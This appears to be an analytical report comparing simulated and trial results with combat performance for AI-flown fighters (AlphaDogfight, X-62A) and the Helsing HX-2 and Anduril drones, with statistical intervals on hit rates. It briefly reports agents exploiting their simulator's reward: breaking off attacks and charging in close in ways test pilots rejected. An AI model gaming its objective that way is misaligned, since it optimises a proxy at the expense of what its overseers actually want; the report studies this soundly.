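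This fits what happened in the final. Pope and colleagues report that their agent scored 7% more shots than Heron's, but from further away, and that it seemed to stop attacking inside 800 feet to get into position for the next pass. Heron's agent kept coming. Lockheed's agent usually died in the first exchange, and the fight ended with Heron's agent alive but low on health. At a closing speed of 1,250 feet per second, an agent that stops shooting at 800 feet does 0.77 damage and takes 1. (The calculation assumes straight flight and perfect aim, so it shows the incentive and doesn't reproduce the actual fights.)

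The Lockheed team suspected one of its training methods. To give the agent more practice at shooting, the engineers had multiplied both aircraft's health by ten, and the agent apparently learned to plan for longer fights than the real rules allowed.

Two aircraft 500 feet apart and closing at 1,250 feet per second will collide in 0.4 seconds. The simulator's reward counted only damage done to the opponent, so a win with 1% of health left counted as much as a win without taking a hit. Pope and colleagues thought their more cautious agent might do better in real operations, where self-preservation matters more.

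The team also ran into a transfer problem within the simulator. When the same agent ran on a different type of graphics processor, the same inputs produced outputs that differed by around a millionth. The agent made fifty decisions a second, so these differences compounded until the simulated F-16 flew a different path, sometimes different enough to turn a win into a loss. The engineers fixed this by cutting the agent's inputs to six decimal places and its actions to two. Gusts and delays in real flight would introduce much larger differences.

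### What a 5–0 result proves

Five straight wins leave a lot of room for luck. If an agent's true chance of winning each fight is $p$, it wins five in a row with probability $p^5$. The lower end of the usual 95% confidence interval is the value of $p$ at which that probability falls to 2.5%:

$$p = 0.025^{1/5} \approx 0.48.$$

The interval for the agent's win rate runs from about 48% to 100%, so the 5–0 score alone doesn't quite rule out that the agent is no better than the pilot. An evenly matched agent would win 5–0 about once in 32 matches. Raising the lower limit to 90% would take 36 straight wins.

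Two agents each won 5–0, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the results. Treating them as one agent with ten wins in ten gives a lower confidence limit of 69% on the win rate. However, they were different programs, and beating one or two pilots is weak evidence of how an agent would perform against pilots in general. The fights also may not have been independent, since a pilot who is losing can change tactics.

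Lockheed's agent did less well against other AI agents. It won 191 of 300 fights against three of them, lost 57 and drew 52, in the evaluation its developers used to choose the final version from 13 candidates. They chose it because it had the best results in those fights, so it would probably do slightly worse in new fights against the same opponents.

The agents were probably better than the human pilots under AlphaDogfight's rules. But the confidence interval only accounts for chance. It doesn't show whether the head-on attack works with a real gun, or whether anyone would allow it in a real aircraft.

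### Into the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that belongs to the Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Engineers can program it to handle like other aircraft. According to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, the aircraft lets an agent send commands as if the agent were still controlling a simulated version of the jet. Engineers thus removed part of the sim-to-real gap by making the aircraft accept commands the same way the simulator does. A safety pilot on board could disconnect the agent at any time.

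Over several days in December 2022, AI agents from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, the Applied Physics Laboratory and Shield AI, which had bought Heron Systems the year before, flew on the X-62A, a real aircraft, against simulated opponents and with simulated weapons. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, reported no major issues but "some differences" from the simulated results, without saying how large they were.

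The X-62A made 21 test flights for ACE between December 2022 and September 2023. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, an official Air Force announcement, reports that more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software changed over those flights, an average of almost 4,800 per flight. Engineers reprogrammed the agents nearly every day. They were clearly learning fast, but the flights tested a changing system, so the evidence about any one version of an agent comes from a few flights at most.

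In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 for the first time. The crews began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and finished with nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

At that speed and distance, the tactic that won the AlphaDogfight final would hardly have worked. Under the tournament's formula, an aircraft that attacks head-on from 3,000 feet and breaks off at 2,000 does only 11% of the damage it needs. *Autonomy for the World*, a Shield AI case study by company engineer Chris Graham, gives the flights' firm safety limits as a minimum separation of 1,000 feet and a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet. In the simulator, agents could fight down to 1,000 feet above the ground, and 36% of the damage in a full head-on pass came between 500 and 1,000 feet from the opponent.

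### Behaviour that test pilots rejected

Accounts of how the agents behaved in the air seem to conflict. The official reports describe a smooth transition from simulation to flight. But Josh Wallin, a researcher at the think tank CNAS, described problems at the launch of its report on testing military AI. He said that many of the new behaviours that had excited people in simulation were reasons for test pilots to shut off the autonomy and end the test, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*.

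However, the official statements cover different flights. Hefron's remark about the lack of major issues referred to the December 2022 flights. Kohler's announcement that no pilot had to use the safety switch applies only to the dogfights, which began in September 2023. A speaker in a DARPA video about the 2023 work said that there were no violations of the training rules "in this test campaign", but did not give its dates.

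Wallin didn't say which flights he meant, but he said the problem appeared very quickly. The accounts are compatible if pilots cut short some early runs, engineers removed the problem before the dogfights, and DARPA didn't count the interruptions as major issues. DARPA could plausibly have taken that view, because a safety pilot is there to make such interruptions. But nobody has published the number of shut-offs, so this is only the most natural way to reconcile the statements.

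Shield AI's own account supports part of Wallin's. Graham writes that simulation and real flight did not match exactly, and that pilots on early test flights found the agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that limited its closing speed according to its distance from the target. Engineers built the rule into training, and the agent flew more precisely and safely in the next tests.

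An agent trained on AlphaDogfight's scoring would have learned to do exactly what those pilots disliked. It is unclear whether any of this behaviour came from Heron's winning agent, since Shield AI kept retraining its software, but a similar reward would have encouraged any agent to charge in close.

Pilots may find a manoeuvre alarming and reject it even when the jet moves just as the simulator predicted, because the simulated score left out something that matters to people in the aircraft. Shield AI needed the pilots' judgement in the training process, and Wallin likewise recommended that developers involve operators much earlier.

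The pilots' judgement is also an imperfect guide to combat. A manoeuvre that is unacceptable with two people on board may be sensible for an uncrewed aircraft that costs less to lose. If testers train out every such manoeuvre, they may make the agent safer to test but easier to beat. For those tactics, a live test could understate how well the agent would perform in combat.

The fact that the safety switch was not used in the dogfights also doesn't show how often the computer intervened. The X-62A had software limits, which DARPA calls "safety trips", to keep an agent from flying outside permitted conditions or colliding with something. A flight in which these limits had to act would be different evidence from one in which the agent never came near them.

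### The missing score

Hefron and Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, told Defense News (2024) that the X-62A had performed well, but declined to say how often it beat the crewed F-16. Hefron said the purpose was to show that the Air Force could test such agents safely. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, agreed, saying that people who focused on the dogfighting were missing the point.

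Their answer is reasonable, since a first flight test doesn't have to be a contest, and a win-loss record for agents that changed almost daily would be easy to misread. But without the record, outsiders can't compare the live fights with the simulated ones. The public figures don't show whether the sim-to-real gap in win rate is small, large or even negative.

Fortune (2024) reported in May that the X-62A had flown about two dozen more dogfight missions since the first, and that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots. The report gives no scores, so this could describe an agent that wins occasionally or one that nearly always wins.

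Shield AI's co-founder Brandon Tseng told The War Zone in April 2024 that his company's AI fighter pilot won 99.9% of its engagements. In the quoted remark, he didn't identify the opponents or say whether the fights were live or simulated.

Live flights could hardly have provided enough fights to support that figure. By the method used above for the 5–0 result, an agent needs nearly 3,700 straight wins before the lower limit on its true win rate reaches 99.9%. If one unchanged agent flew two dozen flights of ten fights each and won all 240, the limit would be 98.5%. Shield AI says it runs millions of simulated dogfights a day, so the figure very probably comes from simulation, where the company also chose the opponents. The company set a looser standard for letting an agent fly live, which was to kill its opponent in more than 90% of the fights it began with an advantage and die in fewer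 than 10% of those it began at a disadvantage.

The live dogfights also tested only part of a fighter pilot's job. Gregory Search, an Air Force test pilot, points out in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the agent on the X-62A received all the data it needed about its opponent from the opponent itself. The opponent's state fits into fewer than 100 numbers. An aircraft that had to find the same opponent with its own sensors might have to process megabits of data per second, and some of that data would be wrong.

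The flights replaced the simulated aircraft and opponent with real ones but kept the simulator's most generous assumption, that the agent has perfect information. Engineers had good reason to keep it, since an agent that flies badly with perfect information will not fly better with poor information, and faults are easier to find when only one thing has changed. But this means that even a complete win-loss record would mainly measure flying and tactics.

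### Training for the real aircraft

Lockheed's AlphaDogfight team had listed domain randomisation and imperfect information as next steps. A later project, Have Remy, tried domain randomisation on the X-62A. In 2025, students at the Test Pilot School worked with Skunk Works, Lockheed's advanced projects division, on missile-dodging agents. They wanted to know whether agents trained in simplified, randomised simulations could fly a real jet as the simulations predicted.

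The engineers built dozens of agents and tested them in scenarios with varied conditions. According to Aerospace America, the best agents moved from a low-fidelity simulator to a medium-fidelity one and then a high-fidelity one, where students sat in the cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they would later experience in flight. At least five agents controlled the X-62A during half a dozen flights that autumn. The crew took off, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and handed over control.

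Moving an agent from one simulator to another helps test, without a flight, how well it might transfer to the real aircraft. An agent that depends on a mistake in the first simulator will probably lose its advantage in the second, unless the second has the same mistake. Starting with the simplest simulator also saves computing time. Lockheed ran billions of simulated missions and could train an agent in hours, whereas the low-level programs in its AlphaDogfight agent had taken up to a month.

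The jet mostly did what the crews expected, such as rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving from side to side. Once, to go left, an agent banked right and pushed the nose away, which lifted the crew out of their seats. Lieutenant James Wang, an engineer who flew on one of the tests, called his flight "extremely nauseating". A fighter pilot on the project said that some manoeuvres didn't look like any standard way to evade a missile. Nobody reported whether the strange manoeuvres worked better or worse than the standard ones.

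Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) claims "robust sim-to-real transfer" over more than 100 test points, or about 20 per agent if five agents shared them equally. The participants agreed that the method had worked, judging it by whether the agents transferred from simulation to flight. They stressed that the number of missiles avoided was not the focus, and some scenarios were impossible to survive. The company published neither an evasion rate nor a measure of how closely the flights matched the predictions.

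The missiles in the flight tests were still simulated. If the simulated missile turned less tightly than a real one, an agent could learn to escape it with a gentle weave, then fly that weave perfectly in the X-62A and escape the same simulated missile again. The flight would show that the aircraft model was accurate but would not reveal the error in the missile model. Have Remy is therefore good evidence that randomised training can transfer an agent's flying skills to a real fighter, but very weak evidence about whether the agent would survive a missile attack.

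Engineers also recreated in the simulator the behaviour they had seen in flight, corrected the agents there and sent updates to the aircraft within hours. This is a quick form of the predict, test and correct cycle that the Pentagon's validation rules call for. It works well for the aircraft's motion, because every flight produces data on it, but there is no comparable supply of data on an enemy's missiles.

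### A real sensor

Have Heat, another Test Pilot School project, replaced the perfect information with sensor data. In April 2026, the X-62A carried Lockheed's Legion Pod, which detects the heat of other aircraft, and an agent used the pod's data to intercept a live T-38, a small jet trainer. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights.

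Have Heat was an advance on the ACE dogfights because the target no longer had to transmit its position to the agent. An infrared sensor mainly measures direction, so distance is harder to judge than with radar, and Search warns that such sensors can lose a target that doesn't stand out against the sky. Software trained on exact positions could easily fail when the target's estimated position cuts out or jumps. Have Heat shows that an agent can handle at least some of these problems.

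The result is harder to turn into a success rate because Lockheed gives the number of intercepts but not the number of attempts. If the agent succeeded in all of 27 attempts, the lower limit on its true success rate would be 87%. If it needed 40 attempts to make 27 intercepts, its observed rate would be 68%. An intercept meant flying into a tactical position, not shooting the target down. Neither Lockheed nor the Air Force mentions the T-38 trying to escape, hide its heat or release decoys.

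Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes Have Holidays, a parallel project from the same month in which the school put an outside developer's agent on the X-62A and tested stricter software limits. The jet is due to receive a radar next. According to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026), the Air Force asked industry in 2024 for a radar that machine-learning software could control directly, including in ways a human operator couldn't. An agent would then choose where to look as well as how to fly, and its choices in flight would affect the quality of its data.

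### What the flights have left out

The tests have added real components a few at a time, and none has yet combined them all:

| Test | Aircraft | Opponent | Agent's information about it | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | Simulated | Simulated F-16 | Exact | Simulated |
| First X-62A flights, 2022 | Real | Simulated aircraft | From the simulation | Simulated |
| X-62A dogfights, from 2023 | Real | Crewed F-16 | Sent by the F-16 | Simulated |
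| Have Remy, 2025 | Real | Simulated missile | From the simulation | Simulated |
| Have Heat, 2026 | Real | Live T-38 | Infrared sensor | No shots reported |

DARPA's newer programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), is meant to bring more of them together. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent had controlled an F-16 from the ordinary fleet. The jet keeps its original software and is fitted with a kit that lets a pilot switch between human and AI control. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general who managed AIR, told Aerospace America that agents on these aircraft would have to use the same sensors and communications as human pilots, and would have no more information than they do. He said that all previous research had used some kind of simulation in place of what a pilot experiences. Have Heat, which the Air Force had flown in April but didn't reveal until August, was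 at least a partial exception.

AIR's agents will again start with dogfights. They will then fight one opponent at increasing distances, first within visual range and later beyond it, before moving to two against two and finally four against four. A new human pilot may need one to two years to become proficient at four against four. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes AI dogfights within visual range as routine by September 2026, with combat beyond visual range as the next step.

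Long-range combat poses a different problem from dogfighting. In a dogfight, both sides can usually see each other, and the outcome depends on how well they handle their aircraft. At long range, a pilot has to decide from incomplete data whether a radar contact is an enemy, a friend or a decoy, when to fire, and when to turn away from a possible incoming missile. Fast, precise control is less of an advantage there, and mistakes about what the enemy knows are more dangerous.

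Jamming would impair the agents tested so far. Search notes that an aircraft without satellite navigation may have to rely on an inertial system, which tracks its own movement and can drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more. After half an hour, the error could be about 2,400 feet, nearly the full depth of AlphaDogfight's gun zone. If two aircraft shared positions with errors that large, an agent relying on them would aim at the wrong place. It could use its own sensors instead, but an enemy can attack those too, and radar warning receivers sometimes report threats that aren't there.

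None of the published flights has used a live missile or tested an agent against jamming, deliberate deception, or an opponent free to act without restrictions. In the ACE dogfights, the agent faced a single crewed F-16 that kept to a minimum height and distance. The F-16's pilot had no reason to spend months looking for a trick that would make the agent fly into the ground. A wartime opponent would have a reason, and could use any trick it found against every aircraft with the same software.

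AIR's plans include electronic warfare and simulated missiles "at some point", and Valpiani wants to find out how the agents cope with uncertainty, deception and degraded equipment. Even if the agents do badly, those flights will be more informative than another set of dogfights, although the opponents will still follow training rules.

The work is also still at the engineering stage. The U.S. Air Force reports that a developmental test squadron has flown most of the early AIR aircraft tests, so ordinary fighter units have not yet given the system anything like an operational test. DARPA's *AIR* describes plans to move the software from crewed F-16s to an uncrewed aircraft, and DARPA wants the finished agents to go to Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), the Air Force programme for uncrewed jets that fly with crewed fighters. That will mean another transfer, to an airframe that handles differently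 and has no safety pilot to take over. Demand for the X-62A is growing. InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026) reports that the Air Force had hoped to choose three research scenarios for flights in fiscal years 2027 and 2028, and received more than 30 proposals.

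## The HX-2 strike drone in trials and at the front in Ukraine

Unlike those AI fighter pilots, the HX-2, a strike drone made by the Munich company Helsing, has been used in combat. Its results on test ranges look very different from its first results in Ukraine. The comparison is rougher than the headlines suggest, because nearly every figure came from a leak, the manufacturer or soldiers talking to a reporter. The figures all come from live tests, exercises or combat, so they are evidence about the gap between testing and combat, not about the quality of any simulator.

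### What the drone is meant to do

The HX-2 weighs about 12 kg, takes off from a catapult and flies on four electric motors. Helsing says it reaches 220 km/h and can hit targets up to 100 km away. It is a loitering munition, which means it can circle over an area searching for a target, then dive into the target and explode once a human operator has approved the strike. When Helsing (2024) unveiled the drone, it advertised the drone's AI as a defence against jamming.

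Kyiv Post, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, lists three AI functions that the HX-2 was supposed to have. Midcourse guidance is for the long flight to the target area, when jamming can make satellite navigation useless. A drone can navigate without satellites by comparing its camera's view of the ground with stored images. Visual target acquisition picks out possible targets in the video and shows them to the operator. Terminal guidance steers the drone through the last part of its flight, so it can finish the attack even if jamming cuts the operator's radio link.

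DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine* describes the drone as immune to jammers once the operator has locked onto a target. Until then, the operator needs a working video link. Suppose a jammer cuts the link 3 km from the target, about 50 seconds' flight at top speed. The drone can still finish the attack if the operator locked on at 4 km, but not if it has to be within 1 km for the operator to recognise the target. The value of terminal guidance therefore depends heavily on the distance at which the operator can recognise a target on camera.

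### High scores on test ranges

| Date | Setting | Result | What counts as an attempt | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Munster, Germany | 17 of 17 hit | A launch | Leak to the press |
| 2025 | Front in Ukraine | 25% could launch | A drone; total unknown | German ministry presentation |
| Apparently 2025 | Front in Ukraine | 5 of 14 hit | A deployment | Ukrainian document |
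| May 2026 | Pabradė, Lithuania | 15 of 17 hit | A drone | US military, by one account |
| August 2026 | Front in Ukraine | About 80% hit | A launch; total unknown | Soldiers in a state-owned outlet's video |
| September–October 2026 | Santa Margarida, Portugal | "100%" | Not stated | Helsing |

The Munster result comes from a secret trial in which the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, compared rival drones. Kohanets and Frolova relay the leaked score from Defence Express in *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate*. According to a Süddeutsche Zeitung article quoted by IMI, a German research group critical of the military, the drones carried no live warheads, and the Bundeswehr also used the flights to assess the software and familiarise future operators with the drones. In December 2025 General Carsten Breuer, the head of the Bundeswehr, said the hit probability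 was above 90%. His figure covered both the HX-2 and the Virtus, a rival drone from the Berlin company Stark, and he did not say how many launches there were.

British soldiers also tried the HX-2 in Kenya in October 2025. Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark* describes 35-degree heat, torrential rain and flying termites. *The British Army tests the Helsing HX-2 in Kenya* (Molinelli, 2025) reports that the HX-2 flew 15 times and that Helsing's staff carried out only the first launch, so the trial was closer to an operational test than a company demonstration would be. It doesn't report how many drones hit. Jalopnik's *Peter Thiel-Funded War Drone Demonstration Goes Up In Flames (Literally)*, relaying the Financial Times, credits Helsing with five targets at the British trial. Dividing five by 15 would give a valid hit rate only if every flight was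 an attempted strike and both figures cover the same flights, which is not known.

Helsing (2026) claims hit rates "very close to or of 100%" in military tests in Germany, the UK and Kenya. Only the result from Munster, Germany, comes with a usable figure for the number of attempts.

### Failed launches and missing software

Fiorenza's *Ukraine conflict* reports that Helsing had HX-2s in Ukraine by July 2025, when its vice-president of sales expected the drone to complete its qualification there within weeks. In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that the front-line tests had gone badly, based mainly on a presentation dated 20 November 2025. European Pravda's *Media* (2026) attributes the presentation to a unit under General Gunter Schneider, head of the armed forces department at Germany's Defence Ministry.

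According to the presentation, only 25% of the HX-2s could launch in tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment. Three of Bloomberg's sources blamed mechanical problems with the catapult, according to Militarnyi's *WELT* reports. Three sources also said that jamming near the front cut the drones' links to their operators.

Terminal guidance should have helped with that, but the drones apparently didn't have it. According to Kyiv Post's account of the presentation, the HX-2 and Helsing's earlier strike drone, the HF-1, had none of the AI components needed for the three functions. European Pravda reports only that some components were missing. The difference matters because a drone with only terminal guidance could still finish an attack after losing its link.

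Helsing said it didn't know of the presentation and denied that the HX-2 often failed at take-off. It told The Defense Post that Bloomberg's main source was "unapproved and unverified." A ministry spokeswoman confirmed that the ministry's management had neither reviewed nor approved the presentation. The slides were therefore not the ministry's official view, but a unit inside the ministry compiled them, and the lack of approval doesn't make the figures wrong.

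Helsing described the tests as a success. It called the documented hit rate of the first flights "encouraging", and said that Ukraine had approved the drone for front-line use and that the unit that tested it had asked for more than 1,000 more. Bloomberg's sources said that the setbacks had reduced Ukrainian demand. These statements could both be true, because a unit can request drones that Kyiv does not order. Helsing was also confident that the drone's "test performance will translate well into high hit rates on the battlefield", meaning that it expected only a small gap between test and combat performance.

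### Five hits in 14

Soon afterwards, Politico cited internal German ministry information that the HX-2 had reached its target in five of 14 deployments at the front, or 36% (reprinted by ECCI as *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine*, 2026). Die Welt reported that the figure came from a Ukrainian document submitted to the ministry. It therefore seems to come from the drone's users, who had less reason than the manufacturer to overstate its performance.

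Both newspapers reported that technical faults, not Russian countermeasures, caused most of the losses. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* opens by blaming Russian jamming, but the faults it lists are also technical. One was an unstable video link. Crews can find it hard to tell a poor link from a jammed one, so some of these cases may have been misattributed.

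Politico also reports "rigid sensor systems", Militarnyi a "rigid touch control technology" and Defence24 a fixed camera without zoom. These are probably the same fault. The Ukrainian adjective for "sensor" also means "touch-sensitive", so "touch control" looks like a translation error. Militarnyi and Defence24 also describe much the same consequence, that crews had to fly dangerously to do their job. If this reading is right, there is little evidence that the operators' controls were at fault.

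A fixed camera is a serious handicap. For example, a hypothetical camera with a 60-degree field of view and a picture 1,920 pixels wide would capture about 1,150 metres of ground from 1 km away, and a 7-metre lorry would be only 12 pixels long. The crew would have to halve the distance to double that number, which would give Russian soldiers more time to shoot the drone down and let a nearby jammer interfere more strongly with its link.

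The 25% launch rate and the 36% hit rate can't describe the same attempts, because five hits in 14 attempts require at least five launches, which is more than 25% of 14. If the 14 attempts exclude drones that never took off, the hit rate per attempted launch would be only about 9%, but 14 successful launches at a 25% launch rate would imply 56 drones. Helsing told Politico that it had deployed only a "low double-digit" number at the front. Unless that number leaves out drones that failed to take off, the two rates more likely come from different periods or units, and multiplying them would not give a valid overall hit rate.

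Helsing argued that the sample was far too small to support conclusions about combat performance, and that lower hit rates are not unusual in combat. German officials and company representatives added that the data described an earlier version of the drone. Experience with other drones gives this argument some support. Resilience Media quotes Alex Kinash of the drone technology company Vermeer as saying that "nothing" works when it first arrives at the front, and that companies then adapt their equipment quickly.

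### A crew near Pokrovsk

A reporter joined an HX-2 crew near the city of Pokrovsk in March for DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (July 2026). The crew had picked the day for its weather. The motor didn't start on the first launch attempt, and a sergeant in the unit said the drone had had trouble connecting to its ground station. The drone took off on a later attempt, but clouds had gathered, the pilot had difficulty navigating, and the crew abandoned the flight. On its next mission, without the reporter, the crew hit a truck, and a reconnaissance drone filmed the strike.

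The crew's commander said that the HX-2 could identify targets by itself and flew on autonomously after the pilot confirmed one. So at least some of the AI functions that were reportedly missing in November 2025 worked on this crew's drones. But the software couldn't detect whether a target had already been destroyed, and the commander considered the drone vulnerable to electronic warfare, like most others.

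Helsing told DW that the HX-2 had not yet flown often enough at the front for a fundamental assessment, and that the company was adapting the drone to changing Russian jamming. Helsing didn't answer a question about the hit rate. The sergeant said that the HF-1 had also started badly but, after improvements, had hit more than half of its targets around Pokrovsk.

### Fifteen of 17 in Lithuania

In May 2026 American soldiers used the HX-2 in Project Flytrap, a US Army exercise in Lithuania mainly about defence against drones. *Ukraine-Proven Helsing HX-2 Drone Gets US Army Trial Run in Lithuania* (Litnarovych, 2026) reports, citing Axios, that 17 drones made 15 successful engagements and had two near misses. Militarnyi's *U.S. Army Tests German HX-2 Drones Already Used by Ukraine* attributes the count to the US military, and a Helsing representative confirmed the success to Litnarovych's outlet.

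Alex Miller, the US Army's chief technology officer, said users had told him that the drone could find and track targets with onboard computer vision and fly under jamming. This evidence for the AI is encouraging but second-hand. Miller also said that Helsing had brought its hardware and software engineers, support that a front-line crew can't count on.

Two samples this small call for an interval that allows for chance. If a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ attempts succeed, the 95% Wilson interval for the true success rate is

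$$\frac{\hat{p}+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z=1.96.$$

The interval runs from about 16% to 61% for five hits in 14, and from about 66% to 97% for 15 in 17. The method used earlier for the 5–0 dogfights gives slightly wider intervals. The observed difference is 53 percentage points, and combining the two intervals by Newcombe's standard method gives a range of about 18 to 74 points for the true difference.

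Helsing is therefore right that 14 deployments are too few to determine the hit rate precisely, but even the top of the interval, 61%, is far below the rates the company reported from its trials.

The 53-point difference does not isolate the gap between testing and combat. Helsing had months to improve the drone between the two samples, and may have installed AI functions in that time. The Ukrainian figure covers deployments, while the American figure covers "engagements" by drones, which nobody defined. The distances and targets probably differed as well.

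The Wilson interval also assumes that the flights are independent. If all 14 drones in Ukraine had the same poor camera and weak video link, one design fault could have caused many of the misses. The 14 flights would then be good evidence about that version of the drone in those conditions, but much weaker evidence about the HX-2 in general.

The Munster trial was closer in time to the drone's use at the front. The drones hit their targets in all 17 launches (Wilson interval 82% to 100%), a hit rate 64 percentage points higher than at the front, with an interval of about 33 to 84 points. Even for this comparison, it is not public whether the drones had the same hardware and software.

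### Later figures

In August 2026, soldiers of Ukraine's 59th Brigade said in a video by the state-owned outlet UNITED24 Media that about 80% of the HX-2s they launched hit their targets. According to DraftIDF's account of the video, the other 20% failed because of faulty catapult launches or extreme signal losses. The 80% seems to be a rate per attempted launch, which is a demanding measure because it counts failed launches as misses. However, the soldiers gave no totals, and a state outlet has reasons to film a crew that is doing well.

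If the figure is roughly right, the drone had improved a lot since the first tests. The crew may also have been unusually skilled or had easier targets. One successful strike was on a rocket launcher parked well away from its firing position.

Helsing reported another perfect score that autumn, from a European Defence Agency trial in Portugal. *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026) describes three weeks of testing that included moving targets and complete loss of satellite navigation all the way to the target. These conditions are harder than those on a calm range, but Helsing did not say how many flights were made. The problem that Bloomberg's sources described in Ukraine was also a different one, jamming of the link to the operator, not satellite navigation.

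A defence industry source told Rozouvan that Ukrainian forces had flown thousands of HX-2 missions since October 2025. If so, most of them must have come after Helsing told DW that there had been too few to judge, and the sample would no longer be too small. For example, a hit rate of 80% over 2,000 missions would have a margin of error of less than 2 percentage points, but no such count is public.

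### How far the AI was to blame

Most of the known faults, such as a bad catapult, a motor that won't start and a camera without zoom, are ordinary engineering problems that would also have stopped a drone with no AI. The documents also mention limits in target acquisition. These could be due to weak recognition software, but they could equally be due to a camera that gave the crew and the software too little detail.

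If the AI functions were missing, the 2025 tests were largely tests of a remotely piloted drone. Five hits in 14 would then be very weak evidence of how well Helsing's AI guides a drone to a target, though the company would still have failed to deliver what it had advertised. Terminal guidance is supposed to help operators with an unstable video link, so its absence would probably have worsened the effects of the hardware faults.

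On the flight near Pokrovsk, the pilot had trouble navigating under an overcast sky. A limit of the AI itself may explain this, because visual navigation needs a view of the ground, but DW doesn't identify the cause.

Technical failures also hide weaknesses that an enemy could exploit, because a drone that fails to leave its catapult is never exposed to jamming. Defence24 cites a briefing to the UK Parliament that mentions reports attributing 75% of Ukrainian drone losses to Russian electronic warfare. As Helsing fixes the mechanical faults, more HX-2s will fly far enough to face Russian jamming, and the remaining losses will be better evidence of how well the AI performs.

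### Germany's order

Germany was deciding on its own purchase while these reports were coming out. On 25 February 2026 the German parliament's budget committee approved contracts with Helsing and Stark worth a combined €536 million, according to AFP's *German MPs approve military drones deal with start-ups Stark, Helsing* (2026). Helsing's share was €267.7 million for 4,350 HX-2s, simulators and other equipment, according to the tender seen by Politico. That is about €61,500 per drone, including the simulators and other equipment.

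The tender also contained options for up to 20,000 more drones. Helsing's contract could have grown to €1.46 billion under the terms in procurement documents that the Financial Times obtained and Resilience Media described. Table.Media's *Bundestag’s Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026) reports that the committee capped each company's contract at €1 billion and required a new vote for anything beyond that.

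The committee members had conflicting evidence. Breuer had said publicly that a hit probability above 90% was good enough to start buying. Bloomberg had reported the failed launches, and Politico had published the five hits in 14 before the vote. Two officials told Politico that the ministry was taking the Ukrainian data into account, but it is unclear whether the committee saw the document. According to Table.Media's *Helsing drones* (2026), parliament's defence rapporteurs had seen no risk to the purchase in January, after the first critical reports. It was also unclear whether Germany would get the same version of the drone as Ukraine. Helsing cited confidentiality when Politico asked about differences between versions.

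The contract offers some protection against a bad purchase. Defence24 reports that it ties the order to strict performance targets. Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026) reports that, under a condition set by the Bundestag, the ministry may buy drones in series only after the HX-2 passes qualification, and that by November 2026 the firm orders covered only munitions for the qualification tests. CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026) adds that the contracts contain defined termination criteria and innovation clauses to keep up with fast-changing technology. Updates are useful against an enemy who adapts, but the drone Germany receives in a few years may differ from the one it tested.

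In November 2026 the Bundeswehr announced that the HX-2 and the Virtus had passed tests with live warheads, held mainly at its range in Meppen. *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026) reports that the procurement office disclosed neither the number of shots nor the success rates. The tests concentrated on the final approach and the warhead's effect rather than on earlier steps, such as launching and finding the target, where the HX-2 had struggled in Ukraine.

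Later that month, the German brigade in Lithuania used loitering munitions in an exercise for the first time, according to the Bundeswehr's *Heer testet in Litauen Kamikazedrohnen* (2026). InternetUA reports that both drones hit tank targets with inert warheads, again without giving a count. The army plans to start equipping the brigade in 2027. Qualification is still under way, and the hit rate required of the HX-2 is not public.

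## American autonomous systems in exercises and combat

Anduril, founded in 2017, makes drones and Lattice, a program that directs many uncrewed machines at once. Like Helsing, it sent drones to Ukraine that had trouble with Russian jamming. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* (November 2025) reports that the company sent about 40 Ghosts, which are small reconnaissance helicopters, early in the war. According to a person with direct knowledge, Anduril had misunderstood how terrain and satellite navigation jamming could disrupt a flight plan.

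Ukraine received about 100 of Anduril's Altius drones, which have wings and can carry explosives, in 2023. The SBU, Ukraine's security service, stopped using them in 2024 because they often lost communications and failed to strike their targets, according to Razomua.media's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems*. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said in March 2025 that Altius drones had destroyed Russian targets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Both statements could be true, since a few strikes on expensive air defence equipment would add up to that much.

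Anduril concedes that both drones struggled at first. In *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Chomsky reports the company's statement that heavy jamming early in the war left many drones with hit rates of only 10 to 15%. Anduril didn't say what counted as an attempt or give separate figures for its own drones.

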